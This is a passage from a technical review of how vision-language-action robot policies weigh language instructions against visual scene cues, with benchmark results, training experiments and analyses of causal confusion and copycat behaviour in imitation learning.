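All six models gave the image more weight when its ideal weight was higher, but by only 11 to 82% of the ideal increase. These percentages assume that every position in the stated interval is equally likely. If the positions instead follow a bell curve, two models reach 99%. Four of the six models use language models from the Qwen family, so the six results are not independent.

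The average weights don't show how the models produced their answers. Depending on the model, 39 to 78% of answers were exactly the midpoint of the stated interval. If the image puts the marker at 0.6 and the interval's midpoint is 0.5, an image weight of 0.3 could mean that the model answers 0.53 every time, or 0.5 in seven trials out of ten and 0.6 in the other three. Only the first behaviour resembles the human rule, and the frequent midpoint answers suggest that the models are often closer to the second. When Xie and Alanwar made the image hard to read by removing the ruler's markings, five models gave the image an average weight of at most 0.07, although the ideal was up to 0.20.

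The human rule applies only loosely to a robot choosing between soup and milk. Positions on a line can be averaged, but a gripper that closes halfway between two cans picks up neither. The rule also assumes that both sources describe the same thing. Xie and Alanwar note that people discard a cue when they infer that it has a different source, and an instruction to take the milk refers to a different object from the one the layout suggests. A policy that follows the instruction completely in such a case doesn't violate any sensible rule for combining evidence.

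### Swapping the instruction

For the robot experiments, Xie and Alanwar started each episode from the normal arrangement of one task and gave the policy the instruction for another task that was possible in the same scene. At the end, they checked every task's formal goal conditions to record which task, if any, the robot had completed. They also degraded the instruction in stages. On Goal, where only the instruction indicates the task, the robot completed the requested task in the following percentages of episodes.

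| Instruction | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 97% | 97% |
| Paraphrase | 97% | 96% |
| Content words only | 74% | 82% |
| 30% of words deleted | 67% | 77% |
| Random letters or empty | 10–13% | 7–12% |

Both policies can therefore use an instruction and even tolerate some damage to it. In the same test on Object, however, OpenVLA-OFT completed the requested task in only 0 to 1% of episodes and the scene's original task in nearly all the others, even when the instruction clearly named another object in view. π0.5 completed the requested task in 28% of episodes, the original task in 30%, and neither in 42%.

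Xie and Alanwar repeated the test with a single OpenVLA-OFT policy trained on all four suites, and it completed the requested task in 98% of Goal episodes and 0% of Object episodes. OpenVLA-OFT's two results therefore don't come from comparing differently trained networks. The same policy follows the instruction in Goal scenes and performs the scene's usual task in Object scenes, so it ignores language only in particular scenes.

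The 42% of episodes in which π0.5 completed neither task are harder to interpret. Xie and Alanwar describe π0.5 as giving the redundant instruction a weight that hurts performance when the instruction contradicts the scene. The figures fit that description, but they would also fit a policy that starts towards one object and then switches to the other, or one that is disrupted by an unfamiliar pairing of scene and instruction. The test can't distinguish these cases because it records completed tasks but not the arm's path.

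The results suggest that a policy relies on an instruction to the extent that the instruction adds information in training. But this is a correlation across only three suites, and Xie and Alanwar tried and failed to produce the effect in training with a coloured tag that identified each task.

Grant and colleagues infer that π0.5 needs an object name to start the task but doesn't use it to decide where to go. When they changed the object's name in the instruction and kept the scene the same, they found no statistically significant difference in where the gripper ended up, either on Object (220 episodes) or on Goal (180). On Goal, their inference is hard to reconcile with the 97% that Xie and Alanwar report. It is also hard to reconcile with Grant and colleagues' finding that completion of the scene's assigned task fell from 91.5% to 0% when they gave π0.5 the full instruction of a different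 Goal task. In that test, the instruction did change what the arm did. The two tests may have given different results because changing only the name can produce an instruction that matches none of the trained tasks, whereas a complete swap always uses one from training.

### LIBERO-CF

Fang and colleagues extended the conflict test to tasks that the policies had not practised. Their benchmark, LIBERO-CF, assigns 50 new instructions to LIBERO layouts. Some ask for an object that was only in the background during training, others ask for a different item or a longer sequence with new targets, and 15 involve objects absent from the fine-tuning data. For both the new and the original tasks, the benchmark measures whether the gripper touches the requested object and whether the robot completes the task. The results, averaged over the benchmark, were as follows:

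| Policy | Touches requested object | Completes requested task | Touches original object | Completes original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |

All three policies completed the original task far more often than the requested one. This is strong evidence of the scene shortcut, because the robot performed a specific, unrequested task rather than simply failing.

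The low completion rates for requested tasks are weaker evidence, because a robot may go to the right object and then fail at a movement it has never practised. π0.5 seems to have done this in many of the episodes in which it touched the requested object. Touching is a better measure of whether the instruction had an effect, but the gripper can touch an object by accident or touch both objects in one episode. In the suite that targets background objects, π0 touched the requested object in 70.9% of episodes and the original one in 37.1%, so it touched both in at least 8%.

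To test whether the original object was drawing the arm away, Fang and colleagues removed it from the scenes in that suite and kept the instructions the same. On average, contact with the requested object rose from 39.0 to 64.4%, and completion rose from 20 to 40%. For OpenVLA-OFT, contact rose from 6.8 to 31.9%. The original object clearly draws the arm away from the requested one. But removing an object also leaves the arm fewer places to go, so some of the new contacts may have happened regardless of the instruction. Running the altered scenes with an empty instruction would show how many.

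Fang and colleagues then used the difference between a policy's actions with and without an instruction to make it follow language better. If $a_L$ is the action chunk with the instruction and $a_0$ the chunk without it, the robot performs

$$a = a_0 + \omega\,(a_L - a_0)$$

With ω = 1, this is the policy's normal action, and a larger ω amplifies the changes the instruction makes. When π0.5 itself supplied both chunks, its contact with the requested object rose from 30.8% to 40.5%. So the instruction already shifts π0.5's movements in a useful direction some of the time, even though the policy often goes to the wrong object. OpenVLA-OFT's contact rose only from 4.7% to 5.8%, as one would expect if the instruction hardly changes its actions in these scenes.

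Taking $a_0$ from a separate policy trained without language had larger effects, mainly on the original task. π0.5's completion rate for that task fell by about 25 points, from 60.9% to 36.2% of episodes, while its rate for the requested task rose by only 8.5 points, to 21.7%. Weakening the scene shortcut does not by itself give the robot the skill to do a different task.

### Moving the objects

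Other benchmarks keep the instruction correct and change the scene. In LIBERO-PRO, Zhou and colleagues (2025) moved objects away from their training positions. Grant and colleagues report that OpenVLA and π0 then failed in every suite, while π0.5's success fell from 92–98% to 8–38%. The requested object was still visible and named in the instruction. Success also fell to about 0% when the instruction asked for a task outside the training set. By contrast, Xie and Alanwar report that corrupted instructions left the policies' outputs unchanged.

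LIBERO-Plus, by Fei and colleagues (2025), varies seven aspects of an episode. Xie and Alanwar report that modest changes to the camera's viewpoint or the robot's initial state reduced success from 95% to below 30%, whereas changes to the instruction reduced it by about 25 points, the second-smallest drop of the seven. Fei and colleagues' preprint concluded too broadly that the models "tend to ignore language instructions completely", since in the same benchmark a policy that kept most of its success on Object without an instruction lost most of it on Goal.

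The sizes of these losses don't rank the modalities by importance either. Changes to a sentence and shifts of a camera can't be measured in a common unit, and a larger shift would cause a larger loss. How large the effect should be also depends on the change. A policy that understands language should be unaffected by a paraphrase but should act differently when the instruction names another object.

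The relocation results also complicate the claim that vision dominates. A policy that relied on the current image to find the object would reach for it in its new position. These policies seem to use the image to recognise the scene but often fail to use it to locate the target. They may instead be taking an instruction shortcut, going to where the named object stood in training. Success rates alone can't confirm this, because an arm also fails if it reaches for the right object and misses by a centimetre. A test has to record where the gripper closed, as Zhang and colleagues did when they swapped the positions of two objects.

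### Conflicting results for π0.5

OpenVLA-OFT's results on Object are almost the same in every study, but π0.5's differ. The table gives π0.5's success without a readable instruction in three studies. Results in brackets are from Grant and colleagues' smaller batch of 50 episodes per suite.

| Study | Object | Spatial | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant and colleagues | 31.6% (22%) | 55.0% (62%) | 5.8% (6%) |
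| Fang and colleagues | 56.6% | 68.2% | 10.2% |
| Xie and Alanwar | 62–72% | 76–79% | 7–12% |

The studies agree on Goal, where every policy has to fail. On Object, Xie and Alanwar's lowest success rate, 62%, is about twice Grant and colleagues' highest. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because Xie and Alanwar ran 50 episodes (five starting arrangements for each of ten tasks), which gives the 62% a margin of error of about 13 points, less than half the gap.

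The wording of the prompts doesn't explain much of the gap either. Grant and colleagues used an empty string, while Xie and Alanwar's range of results covers both an empty string and random letters. Even if the empty string gave their lowest result, 30 points of the gap would remain.

Differences in the checkpoints (the trained weights) are a more plausible cause. Xie and Alanwar used a public version of π0.5 fine-tuned on LIBERO from LeRobot, an open-source robotics library, while Fang and colleagues used the official LIBERO model. Grant and colleagues ran their larger batch with LeRobot's software but do not name the checkpoint. With correct instructions, their π0.5 succeeded on 91.0% of Object episodes, compared with 98.2% in Fang and colleagues' tests, so the two groups probably tested different systems.

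OpenVLA-OFT's score can depend heavily on the checkpoint. When Xie and Alanwar tested it on Spatial without a readable instruction, the version trained on that suite alone scored 61 to 64%, and the version trained on all four suites scored 82 to 86%. The other two studies got 58% and 83.2% on the same suite, each close to the score of one version, so their results may differ because they used different checkpoints.

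The starting arrangements also differ. Grant and colleagues ran 500 episodes per suite, but the software reset each task to the same state every time, so each of the ten tasks was repeated 50 times from one fixed start. The results are therefore precise for those ten arrangements, but not for the suite in general. Elsewhere, they found that π0.5 succeeded on one Long task in 0 of 25 episodes for one range of random seeds, and in 23 and 20 of 25 for the neighbouring ranges. If success without an instruction depends as strongly on the arrangement, using a single start per task could shift the average a lot. Running one checkpoint from both sets of starts would show which factor is responsible.

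The studies also disagree about conflicts. On LIBERO-CF's object suite, Fang and colleagues' π0.5 completed the requested task in 5.8% of episodes and the original task in 66.8%, whereas Xie and Alanwar found 28% and 30%. The choice of new targets may explain some of this difference, but the checkpoints may differ too. Until someone runs these comparisons, we can describe π0.5's reliance on a redundant instruction only for a particular checkpoint and test, not for the model in general.

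### When the inputs agree

A conflict test shows which input a policy follows when its inputs disagree. The result may not apply when the inputs agree, as they do in most situations where robots work. For example, a policy might check whether the instruction fits the layout, use both to choose its target if they match, and use only the layout if they don't. In every episode with a swapped instruction, it would perform the scene's original task, just as a policy that never uses the instruction would. But in normal episodes, the instruction would help determine the first policy's actions.

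Combining the two kinds of test narrows the possibilities. If the imaginary policy moved only when given a matching instruction, removing the instruction would reveal this. For OpenVLA-OFT on Object, swapping, scrambling and deleting the instruction all leave the outcome nearly unchanged, so the instruction likely has little effect in normal episodes too. The remaining alternative is a policy that uses the instruction when it fits the scene and compensates perfectly in every other case. Behaviour can't rule out this more complicated explanation.

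When the instruction and the scene conflict, π0.5 follows the instruction in 28% of Object episodes, follows the scene in 30%, and fails in the remaining 42%. Most of those failures arise only when the inputs disagree, because π0.5 succeeds in over 90% of Object episodes when they match. The 28% and 30% figures don't measure how much each input controls the arm in matching episodes. If the instruction and the layout both indicate the soup, either input could have guided the arm, or both.

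## Training experiments on which of two sufficient inputs a policy learns

A conflict test shows which input a finished policy follows, but not why training produced that policy. When the scene and the instruction are each enough to identify the task, the demonstrations don't determine which one a policy will use. On LIBERO-Object, for example, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 ended up relying on the instruction to very different degrees. To find out what determines a policy's choice of input, researchers leave out an input during training, add an artificial cue, or change the order in which the inputs appear.

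### Training without instructions

Besides their LIBERO runs, Lian and colleagues trained a VLA on simulated humanoid-robot demonstrations with the instruction masked out, then tested it on 24 tabletop tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark. It succeeded in 44.6% of episodes, compared with 47.8% for a version trained with instructions.

The near-equal scores show that a policy can infer most of these tasks from the image, so success on this benchmark is poor evidence that a policy understands instructions. The true effect of having no instruction may be somewhat larger than three points, because both versions fail more than half of the time. For example, if half of all attempts fail for other reasons, such as a poor grasp, choosing the wrong task in 6% of episodes lowers the success rate by only 3 points.

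As on LIBERO, the scores don't show that the version trained with instructions ignored them. Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *SCAP*, on humanoid tabletop tasks of the same kind. They edited the instructions of four tasks to name a different object or destination in the same scene. A VLA trained on complete inputs then achieved the new goal in 27% of episodes and the old one in 32%. The instruction clearly affected what that policy did, although the policy followed the scene slightly more often.

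In their remaining pilot experiment, Lian and colleagues trained on BridgeDataV2 and Fractal, two collections of real-robot recordings. The training loss settled at 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. The first value is over 60% higher, so the instructions helped predict the movements, although Lian and colleagues call the two values comparable. In SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different from the recordings, the policy without instructions almost never succeeded, while a policy with the same architecture and with instructions averaged a 55.2% success rate. Both policies faced unfamiliar images, so those alone can't explain the difference. The scenes may not have revealed the task, or training without instructions may have made the policy more dependent on visual details that the simulator changed.

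### The coloured-tag experiment

Xie and Alanwar tried to create a scene shortcut. They fine-tuned OpenVLA twice on LIBERO-Goal, where a policy normally needs the instruction. In one run, they painted a coloured square in a corner of every training image, with a different colour for each task, so the square identified the task as reliably as the instruction did. The control run had no square.

When the instruction and the square called for different tasks, the tagged policy completed the instructed task in 92% of episodes, against 93% for the control. This contradicts the prediction that a policy drops an instruction whenever the image makes it redundant, in which case the tagged policy would have performed the task that the square indicated. Removing the square, or changing its colour to match the new instruction, altered the results by at most 5 percentage points.

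The policy had not learned to use the square as a backup either. When the instruction was unreadable, it completed the task indicated by the square in only 7 to 8% of episodes, compared with 3 to 6% for the control. Xie and Alanwar conclude that OpenVLA could already follow instructions well enough to fit the demonstrations because of its earlier training, so fine-tuning did not teach it to use the square as well. It is also possible that this training method could not have taught the policy to read such a small square at all. A third training run, with the square but no instruction, would test that.

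### Visual cues that policies did learn

In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result with other cues. They trained policies on pairs of tasks, each task with its own visual cue. In one experiment, the camera viewed two LIBERO-Spatial tasks from different angles. In another, a simulated two-armed robot placed a cube on the left against a brown background or on the right against a white one. A real robot moved a purple cup to the left and a green cup to the right. In some runs, there was a blue towel behind the purple cup.

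They then mismatched the pairs, so that the instruction specified one task and the cue indicated the other. The table gives the percentage of these episodes in which the robot attempted the cue's task. SmolVLA-V1 contains an older vision-language model than SmolVLA does, and SmolVLA-VLM starts with an untrained action expert.

| Policy | Camera angle | Background | Cup colour | Cup colour and towel |
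|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 27.5% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 45% | 100% | 17.5% | 100% |
| SmolVLA-VLM | 17% | 100% | – | – |
| MiniVLA | 100% | – | – | – |
| π0 | 99% | 100% | – | – |
| π0.5 | 100% | 100% | – | – |

The background cue affected SmolVLA despite its zeros. The policy completed the requested task in 98% of episodes when the background matched, but in only 5% when the backgrounds were crossed. The wrong background disrupted the policy without sending the robot to the wrong side.

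The base model is one possible reason these policies learned their cues and Xie and Alanwar's did not. With the same demonstrations, replacing SmolVLA's vision-language model changed how often the policy followed the camera angle. A version with Qwen2.5-VL followed it often, although that model had the best general benchmark scores of those tested. Generating actions with the vision-language model itself, as OpenVLA does, doesn't seem to prevent a policy from relying on the cue, since MiniVLA does the same and followed the camera angle every time.

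The type of cue probably matters too. A policy has to account for the camera angle to steer the arm to the bowl, because the angle changes the whole image, whereas a square in the corner has no bearing on the movement. The real-robot results fit this explanation. Cup colour alone rarely misled either policy, but cup colour and a towel together misled SmolVLA-V1 in every crossed episode. Each of those results comes from a single training run.

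The training also differed. Xie and Alanwar's policy had to distinguish ten colours, whereas each of Gerigk and colleagues' cues had two values. Xie and Alanwar fine-tuned for 15,005 steps with a method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. Gerigk and colleagues don't report how many steps they used, so OpenVLA may have learned the square with longer training. Fine-tuning the same base model on the same schedule, once with the square and once with the camera cue, would show how much the choice of cue matters.

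### Modality competition

Xie and Alanwar use modality competition to explain why the policy did not learn the tag. The idea comes from Huang and colleagues (2022), who proved that when a network processes its modalities separately and combines them late, joint training can leave some of them unlearned. Training adjusts a network in response to its remaining errors, so once one input has lowered the loss, little error remains from which the network can learn to use the other.

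A small model by Lin, Lyu and colleagues shows how this works. Let the correct action be $D$, which is either −1 or +1. The instruction states $D$, and a cue $Z$ in the image always equals $D$ during training. The policy outputs $aZ + dD$, where $a$ is the weight on the image and $d$ the weight on the instruction. Its loss is $\tfrac12(a+d-1)^2$, and training changes the weights at the rates

$$\dot a = g\,(1-a-d) \qquad\qquad \dot d = 1-a-d$$

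where $g$ is how much faster the policy learns from the image. Both rates are proportional to the remaining error, $1-a-d$, so learning stops for both inputs as soon as the two weights add up to 1.

If $g$ is 4 and both weights start at zero, the image's weight ends at 0.8 and the instruction's at 0.2. The policy makes no errors in training, but reversing the image cue makes the output $(0.2-0.8)D = -0.6D$, so the policy goes the wrong way.

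An input that is learned first can keep most of the weight even if the other input is learned faster. If earlier training has already brought the instruction's weight to 0.9, only 0.1 of the error remains, so the image's weight reaches just 0.08 even with $g$ still at 4. Much like the policy trained with the coloured square, this policy would follow the instruction when it conflicts with the image and get little help from the image when the instruction is missing.

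The theory can also explain Gerigk and colleagues' results if we assume that their policies learned faster from the image. But it could explain any result by assuming a suitable head start, which is a weakness unless someone measures the head start before training. Gerigk and colleagues came close to doing so with a score called language share. They swap either the instruction or the image cue, keep the other fixed, and compare how much each swap changes the internal values that produce the action. SmolVLA began fine-tuning with a comparatively high language share, and it followed the visual cues least. But earlier robot training also raised π0's initial language share, and π0 still followed the camera angle in 99% of crossed episodes.

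Huang and colleagues' proof also doesn't apply directly to most VLAs, which mix images and language throughout the network. The best test is therefore to change the competition between the inputs during training and see whether the policy's behaviour changes as expected.

### Separating the action from the instruction

One group of methods begins by splitting the policy into two factors using Bayes' rule:

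$$\pi(a|v,l) \;\propto\; p(a|v)\,p(l|v,a)$$

The first factor represents how plausible each action is in the scene $v$, and the second represents how well each action fits the instruction $l$. In *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, Xu and colleagues train the two parts in that order. For grasping, a pretrained model proposes several grasps from the image, and a second part scores them against the instruction, so language is only needed to select a movement.

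Lian and colleagues' method, LangForce, aims to increase the ratio between the policy with an instruction and the policy without one:

$$\log\frac{\pi(a|v,l)}{p(a|v)} = \log p(l|a,v) - \log p(l|v)$$

The ratio is high when the action gives information about the instruction that the scene doesn't. Its average over the demonstrations is the conditional mutual information $I(A;L|V)$, so the method is still subject to the limit on what an instruction adds.

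LangForce estimates both policies with one network by adding 64 trainable tokens and passing only their contents to the action expert. Each token can attend only to what comes before it in the sequence. When the 64 tokens come before the instruction, they hold information from the image alone, and when they come after it, they can hold information from both the image and the instruction. Another training term rewards the image-only tokens for helping to predict the words of the instruction. But those tokens can't contain anything about the instruction that the image doesn't, so this term doesn't directly measure the ratio that motivates it.

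On SimplerEnv, LangForce raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5% over 480 trials per task. The training recipe works there, but these tests don't show whether the policy relies more on its instruction, because the scene and the instruction never conflict.

In *APT*, Xu and colleagues provide a more direct comparison on LIBERO-PRO. When they replaced the requested object with another in the same scene, LangForce completed the new task in 10 to 48% of episodes, depending on the suite, and π0.5 in at most 1%. When they kept the instruction and swapped the objects' positions, LangForce succeeded in 4 to 11% of episodes on Spatial, Object and Goal, and π0.5 in 17 to 38%. Xu and colleagues suggest that LangForce relies so heavily on language that it makes too little use of the visual information needed to adapt to a new layout. The two policies also differ in architecture and earlier training,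 so the method may not explain the whole trade-off.

### Pretraining with one input missing

A network can't learn to favour an input it doesn't receive. Two methods apply this idea when pretraining the part of the policy that generates movements. One withholds images, and the other withholds language.

In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) removed the images. They first showed the problem in a VLA trained normally on short movements, such as lowering an object. It moved in the instructed direction in 98% of 100 cases with the matching image, but in only 35% with an image from the opposite movement.

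To create training data without images, Lin, Du and colleagues had a vision-language model cut 9,560 robot recordings into short clips and describe the movement in each. Human annotators checked the results and kept 33,116 clips, averaging 46 frames each. The policy learned to predict each movement from its description and the robot's body state, then received images during fine-tuning on the final tasks. As a control, the researchers pretrained another copy on the same clips with the images restored.

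The policies controlled a real arm that had to press one of four buttons, put a book in one of three places on a shelf, or put a drink in one of nine squares. Within each task, the starting scene was the same for every target, so the robot needed the instruction to identify the target. Success averaged 38.3% without pretraining, 48.3% after pretraining with images, 81.7% after pretraining without them, and 83.3% after pretraining on a mixture of both kinds of clip. Each figure comes from 60 attempts by one policy, but the 33-point gap between the matched versions pretrained with and without images is too large to attribute to chance in those attempts. On LIBERO, where the scene usually reveals the task, pretraining without images gave only 0.9 points more than pretraining with them.

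In APT, Xu and colleagues do the reverse. They first train half of the action expert's layers on images and movements, with all language tokens masked and the vision-language model frozen. They then insert the remaining layers, add the instruction and train everything together. On a pick-and-place benchmark with randomised layouts, this method succeeded with unseen objects 84% of the time, compared with 56% for the same design trained in one stage.

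This is hard to explain if vision and language simply compete, because pretraining on images should then give vision a head start and make the policy less responsive to instructions. Xu and colleagues suggest instead that an untrained action expert sends erratic corrections back into the vision-language model and damages its language understanding. If so, any sensible pretraining of the action expert should help.

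Lin, Lyu and colleagues compared the two orders using the same architecture, data and number of training steps. They also tried random masking, in which the first stage hides 30% of the image and instruction tokens. The first three columns of the table show results on the RoboCasa tasks with edited instructions, and the last shows overall success on RoboTwin, a benchmark of tasks for two-armed robots.

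| First stage | Original instruction | After edit: old goal | After edit: new goal | RoboTwin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (complete inputs only) | 54.0% | 32.1% | 27.3% | 42.1% |
| Without images | 54.9% | 22.8% | 35.3% | 42.8% |
| Without language | 57.2% | 35.2% | 31.1% | 50.2% |
| Random masking | 67.2% | 12.2% | 56.5% | 56.5% |

Pretraining without images made the policy less likely to pursue the old goal after an edit, and pretraining without language made it slightly more likely to do so. Both results fit the competition theory. Yet the version pretrained without language did better on RoboTwin. Better movements can raise success rates without weakening the scene shortcut, so Xu and colleagues' gains neither contradict the theory nor show that their policy depends less on the scene.

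*Breaking the Vision-Action Shortcut* (2026) points out that pretraining alone doesn't control how the policy uses images later, which is another limit of these methods. In the small model, though, later training can't completely undo the effect of earlier training. Suppose each cue is independently visible 70% of the time in a long first stage. Whenever the image cue is hidden, only the instruction can reduce the error, so both weights approach 0.59. Training on complete inputs then moves the weights to 0.45 for the image and 0.55 for the instruction, compared with 0.8 and 0.2 without the first stage.

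### Actions that need both inputs

Leaving out an input during pretraining may make the policy worse at tasks that require both. To follow an instruction to take the cup that matches the plate's colour, the policy needs the image to see the colours and the instruction to know that colour matters. Pretraining on either input alone gives the policy no practice at combining them.

Lin, Lyu and colleagues argue that such pretraining can also do lasting damage. They extend the small model with an action that depends on the product of an image cue and an instruction cue. A gate lets the product through only while a parameter $u$ is positive. The product is never available in single-input training, but $u$ also affects another part of the output, and reducing the error there pushes $u$ below zero. With the gate closed, the product has no effect on the output, so later training on complete inputs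 provides no signal to reopen it.

This proves that permanent damage is possible, but the result depends on giving $u$ two roles in the network. The robot experiments don't show clear damage. Lin, Lyu and colleagues had a real robot arm build toy houses, with instructions specifying matching or contrasting roofs. Policies given complete inputs throughout succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts, compared with 11 for those pretrained without language, 7 for those pretrained without images and 13 for those pretrained with random masking. With so few attempts, the differences could be due to chance.

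### Task scrubbing

Task scrubbing, Gerigk and colleagues' method, makes the visual cue harder to use during training. A small classifier tries to predict the task from the average of the image tokens. The classifier learns in the usual way, but the part of the network that produces the image tokens receives its correction with the sign reversed, so it changes in whatever way makes the prediction harder. The policy trains at the same time, with the combined loss

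$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$$

where $w$ sets the strength of the classifier's part. The table gives results before and after scrubbing for the largest difference in camera angle.

| Policy | Completes requested task (crossed cue) | Attempts cue's task (crossed cue) | Success with matching cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10 → 73% | 0 → 0% | 62 → 74% |
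| SmolVLA-V1 | 4 → 64% | 45 → 0% | 37 → 66% |
| MiniVLA | 0 → 26% | 100 → 0% | 50 → 44% |
| π0 | 0 → 48% | 99 → 0% | 70 → 69% |
| π0.5 | 0 → 28% | 100 → 28% | 66 → 45% |

After training, a simple classifier could still identify the task from the image tokens, so the method hadn't erased the cue. But the features that revealed the task kept changing during training, while the instruction indicated it consistently. This is good evidence for competition between the image and the instruction, because the policy stopped following information that the network still contained.

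The outcome still varied between training runs, and one of π0.5's three runs followed the cue in about 90% of crossed episodes even with scrubbing. Gerigk and colleagues also chose $w$ partly by its results on the crossed pairs, so the gains may be smaller when a developer can't test the conflict in advance. The method needs task labels, and they tried it only with two tasks at a time.

The experiments compared scrubbing with a penalty on attention from action tokens to the image. The penalty raised language share above 90% in every policy tested, but π0 still attempted the cue's task in 68% of crossed episodes. A high internal score for language therefore doesn't guarantee that the instruction determines what the robot does.

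### When redundancy is useful

In *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning*, Ryan, Ip and colleagues (2026) want to give vision-language models more redundant information. The models they study answer questions rather than control robots. Datasets for training these models often put the important information only in the image, to make the model look at it. If the image is blurred or ambiguous, the model then has no other source for that information.

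Their method estimates redundant, unique and synergistic information for each training example and selects the examples with the most information unique to the image. The model captions these images, and the captions become part of the text input. On Hateful Memes, a dataset of images with text, adding captions to all training examples raised estimated redundancy by 319% and lowered information unique to the image by 51%. For open-ended questions, where the selection method doesn't work, they captioned a quarter or half of the dataset. They report up to 38.3% fewer errors caused by visual input and a 16.8% improvement in consistency.

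Redundant data can protect a model only if the model learns to use both sources. The coloured square was fully redundant with the instruction, but it barely helped Xie and Alanwar's policy when the instruction was unreadable. Captions may work better because a language model can already read them.

When the scene also indicates the task, it can compensate for a garbled instruction. It does so for OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Object, but that policy also ignores clear requests for a different item. A better policy would follow any readable instruction and use the scene to choose a task only when the instruction is missing or unreadable. Hiding some instructions during training would teach the policy to fall back on the scene, but the data would also need several tasks for the same scene, so that ignoring a readable instruction leads to errors.

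## Action history and body state as redundant inputs

Images and instructions reach a policy from outside, but its action history and much of its body state result from its own earlier actions. When an arm is halfway to the soup, its previous action was a movement towards the soup that the policy selected based on an earlier image and the instruction. The previous action therefore repeats information from both. If an attribution method credits the next movement to the previous action, it hides the influence of the inputs that started the arm moving.

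Information about past actions is also hard to remove. A policy that receives two successive camera frames or joint readings can infer from the difference how the arm just moved, even without the action itself as an input. Blanking its action-history input therefore doesn't remove this information.

### A policy that only copies

Suppose a demonstration has 100 steps. The arm waits, moves to the soup, closes its gripper, carries the soup to the basket and opens its gripper. If the arm repeats one action throughout each phase, the action changes four times. From the second step on, a policy that repeats the previous action will be right on 95 of 99 steps, or about 96%. When the policy runs on its own, however, it starts by waiting and never moves. If someone starts it with a movement instead, it repeats that movement indefinitely.

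If the phases always come in this order, someone who knows the previous action is unsure only about whether the current step is one of the four changes. With $p = 4/99$, this uncertainty averages at most

$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\approx 0.24 \text{ bits per step}$$

The image and the instruction together can add at most 0.24 bits to the previous action. If the five phases are equally long, the entropy of the action is about 2.3 bits, so the previous action accounts for about 90% of the information when counted first. If the images also reveal the phase, they account for all of it when counted first, and the previous action adds nothing. The 0.24 bits missing from the previous action matter more than their size suggests, because they cover the four steps at which the arm has to do something new.

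### When more information makes a policy worse

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that extra inputs can harm a policy that learns from demonstrations. Causal confusion occurs when such a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's actions but doesn't cause them. In the paper's opening example, a car has a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. One network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, and another from the same images with the dashboard masked. Both reach a low training loss, but the first drives badly on the road because it has learned to brake only when the light is already on.

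The car example is an illustration without measurements, but de Haan and colleagues also ran controlled experiments on five tasks. These were MountainCar, in which a car must climb a hill, Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. One policy received its usual observations plus the previous action, shown in the Atari games as a small number on the screen. The comparison policy received random noise in place of the previous action or, in the Atari games, the ordinary screen. Both policies used the same architecture and demonstrations, and both reached almost zero error on demonstrations they had not trained on.

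As the number of demonstrations grew, the policies trained without the previous action as an input approached the expert's reward. The policies trained with that input needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward, or never reached it. In Pong, the policy given the previous action predicted the expert's moves better but played worse.

De Haan and colleagues also cite Wang and colleagues' (2019) results in the video game GTA V, where the extra input was the car's own recent path.

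| Measure | Without history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | 0.989 | 0.834 |
| Distance driven | 269 | 145 |
| Interventions | 1.30 | 2.94 |
| Collisions | 3.38 | 6.49 |

The history improved prediction but roughly halved the distance driven. There were also more interventions and collisions with history, but these differences are smaller than the reported spread of the results with history.

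The expert's braking turns on the brake light, but the policy brakes in response to the light. An attribution method that gives the light most of the credit therefore describes the policy correctly. The error is that the policy brakes for a different reason than the expert, and a score computed on the policy alone can't reveal that.

De Haan and colleagues trained a single policy with random subsets of its inputs hidden to find which inputs caused the expert's actions. They then ran the policy in the environment with different input subsets and kept the subset with the highest reward. On MountainCar and Hopper, this identified the correct inputs within tens of episodes. Recordings alone would not have been enough, because the previous action and its causes occur together in them.

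### Copycat policies

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) traced many cases of causal confusion to the previous action. They expected a policy to become a "copycat" when the expert's actions change slowly and the policy can recover the previous one from its observations.

One study tested whether policies copy their past actions, using six simulated robots. It hid the velocities, so a single observation lacked information the robot needed, and gave the policy two successive observations. A small network then learned to predict each action from the previous nine. In all six tasks, its error was lower on the policy's runs than on the expert's, meaning the policy's actions were easier to predict from past actions. The error was 0.0011 for the policy against 0.0086 for the expert on Hopper, and 0.018 against 0.69 on Humanoid.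 Some HalfCheetah policies never started to move.

Their remedy adds a second network, which tries to recover the previous action $a_{t-1}$ from the policy's internal features $e_t$ and the correct next action $a_t$. The policy learns to make this difficult, which amounts to raising

$$H(a_{t-1}\mid e_t,a_t)$$

Because the second network is already given $a_t$, training pushes the policy to discard only the information specific to the previous action, not what the two actions share. The full method also limits how much information the features can carry. The table gives average rewards over five training runs.

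| Robot | One observation | Two observations | Two, with the remedy | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |

Even with copying, a second observation raised the average reward in five of the six tasks, though barely in Hopper. The history contained both the missing velocities and a harmful shortcut, so it would be misleading to call it simply useful or harmful. Wen and colleagues report that their remedy did not significantly improve performance when the policy worked from images.

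### Recorded data and closed-loop runs

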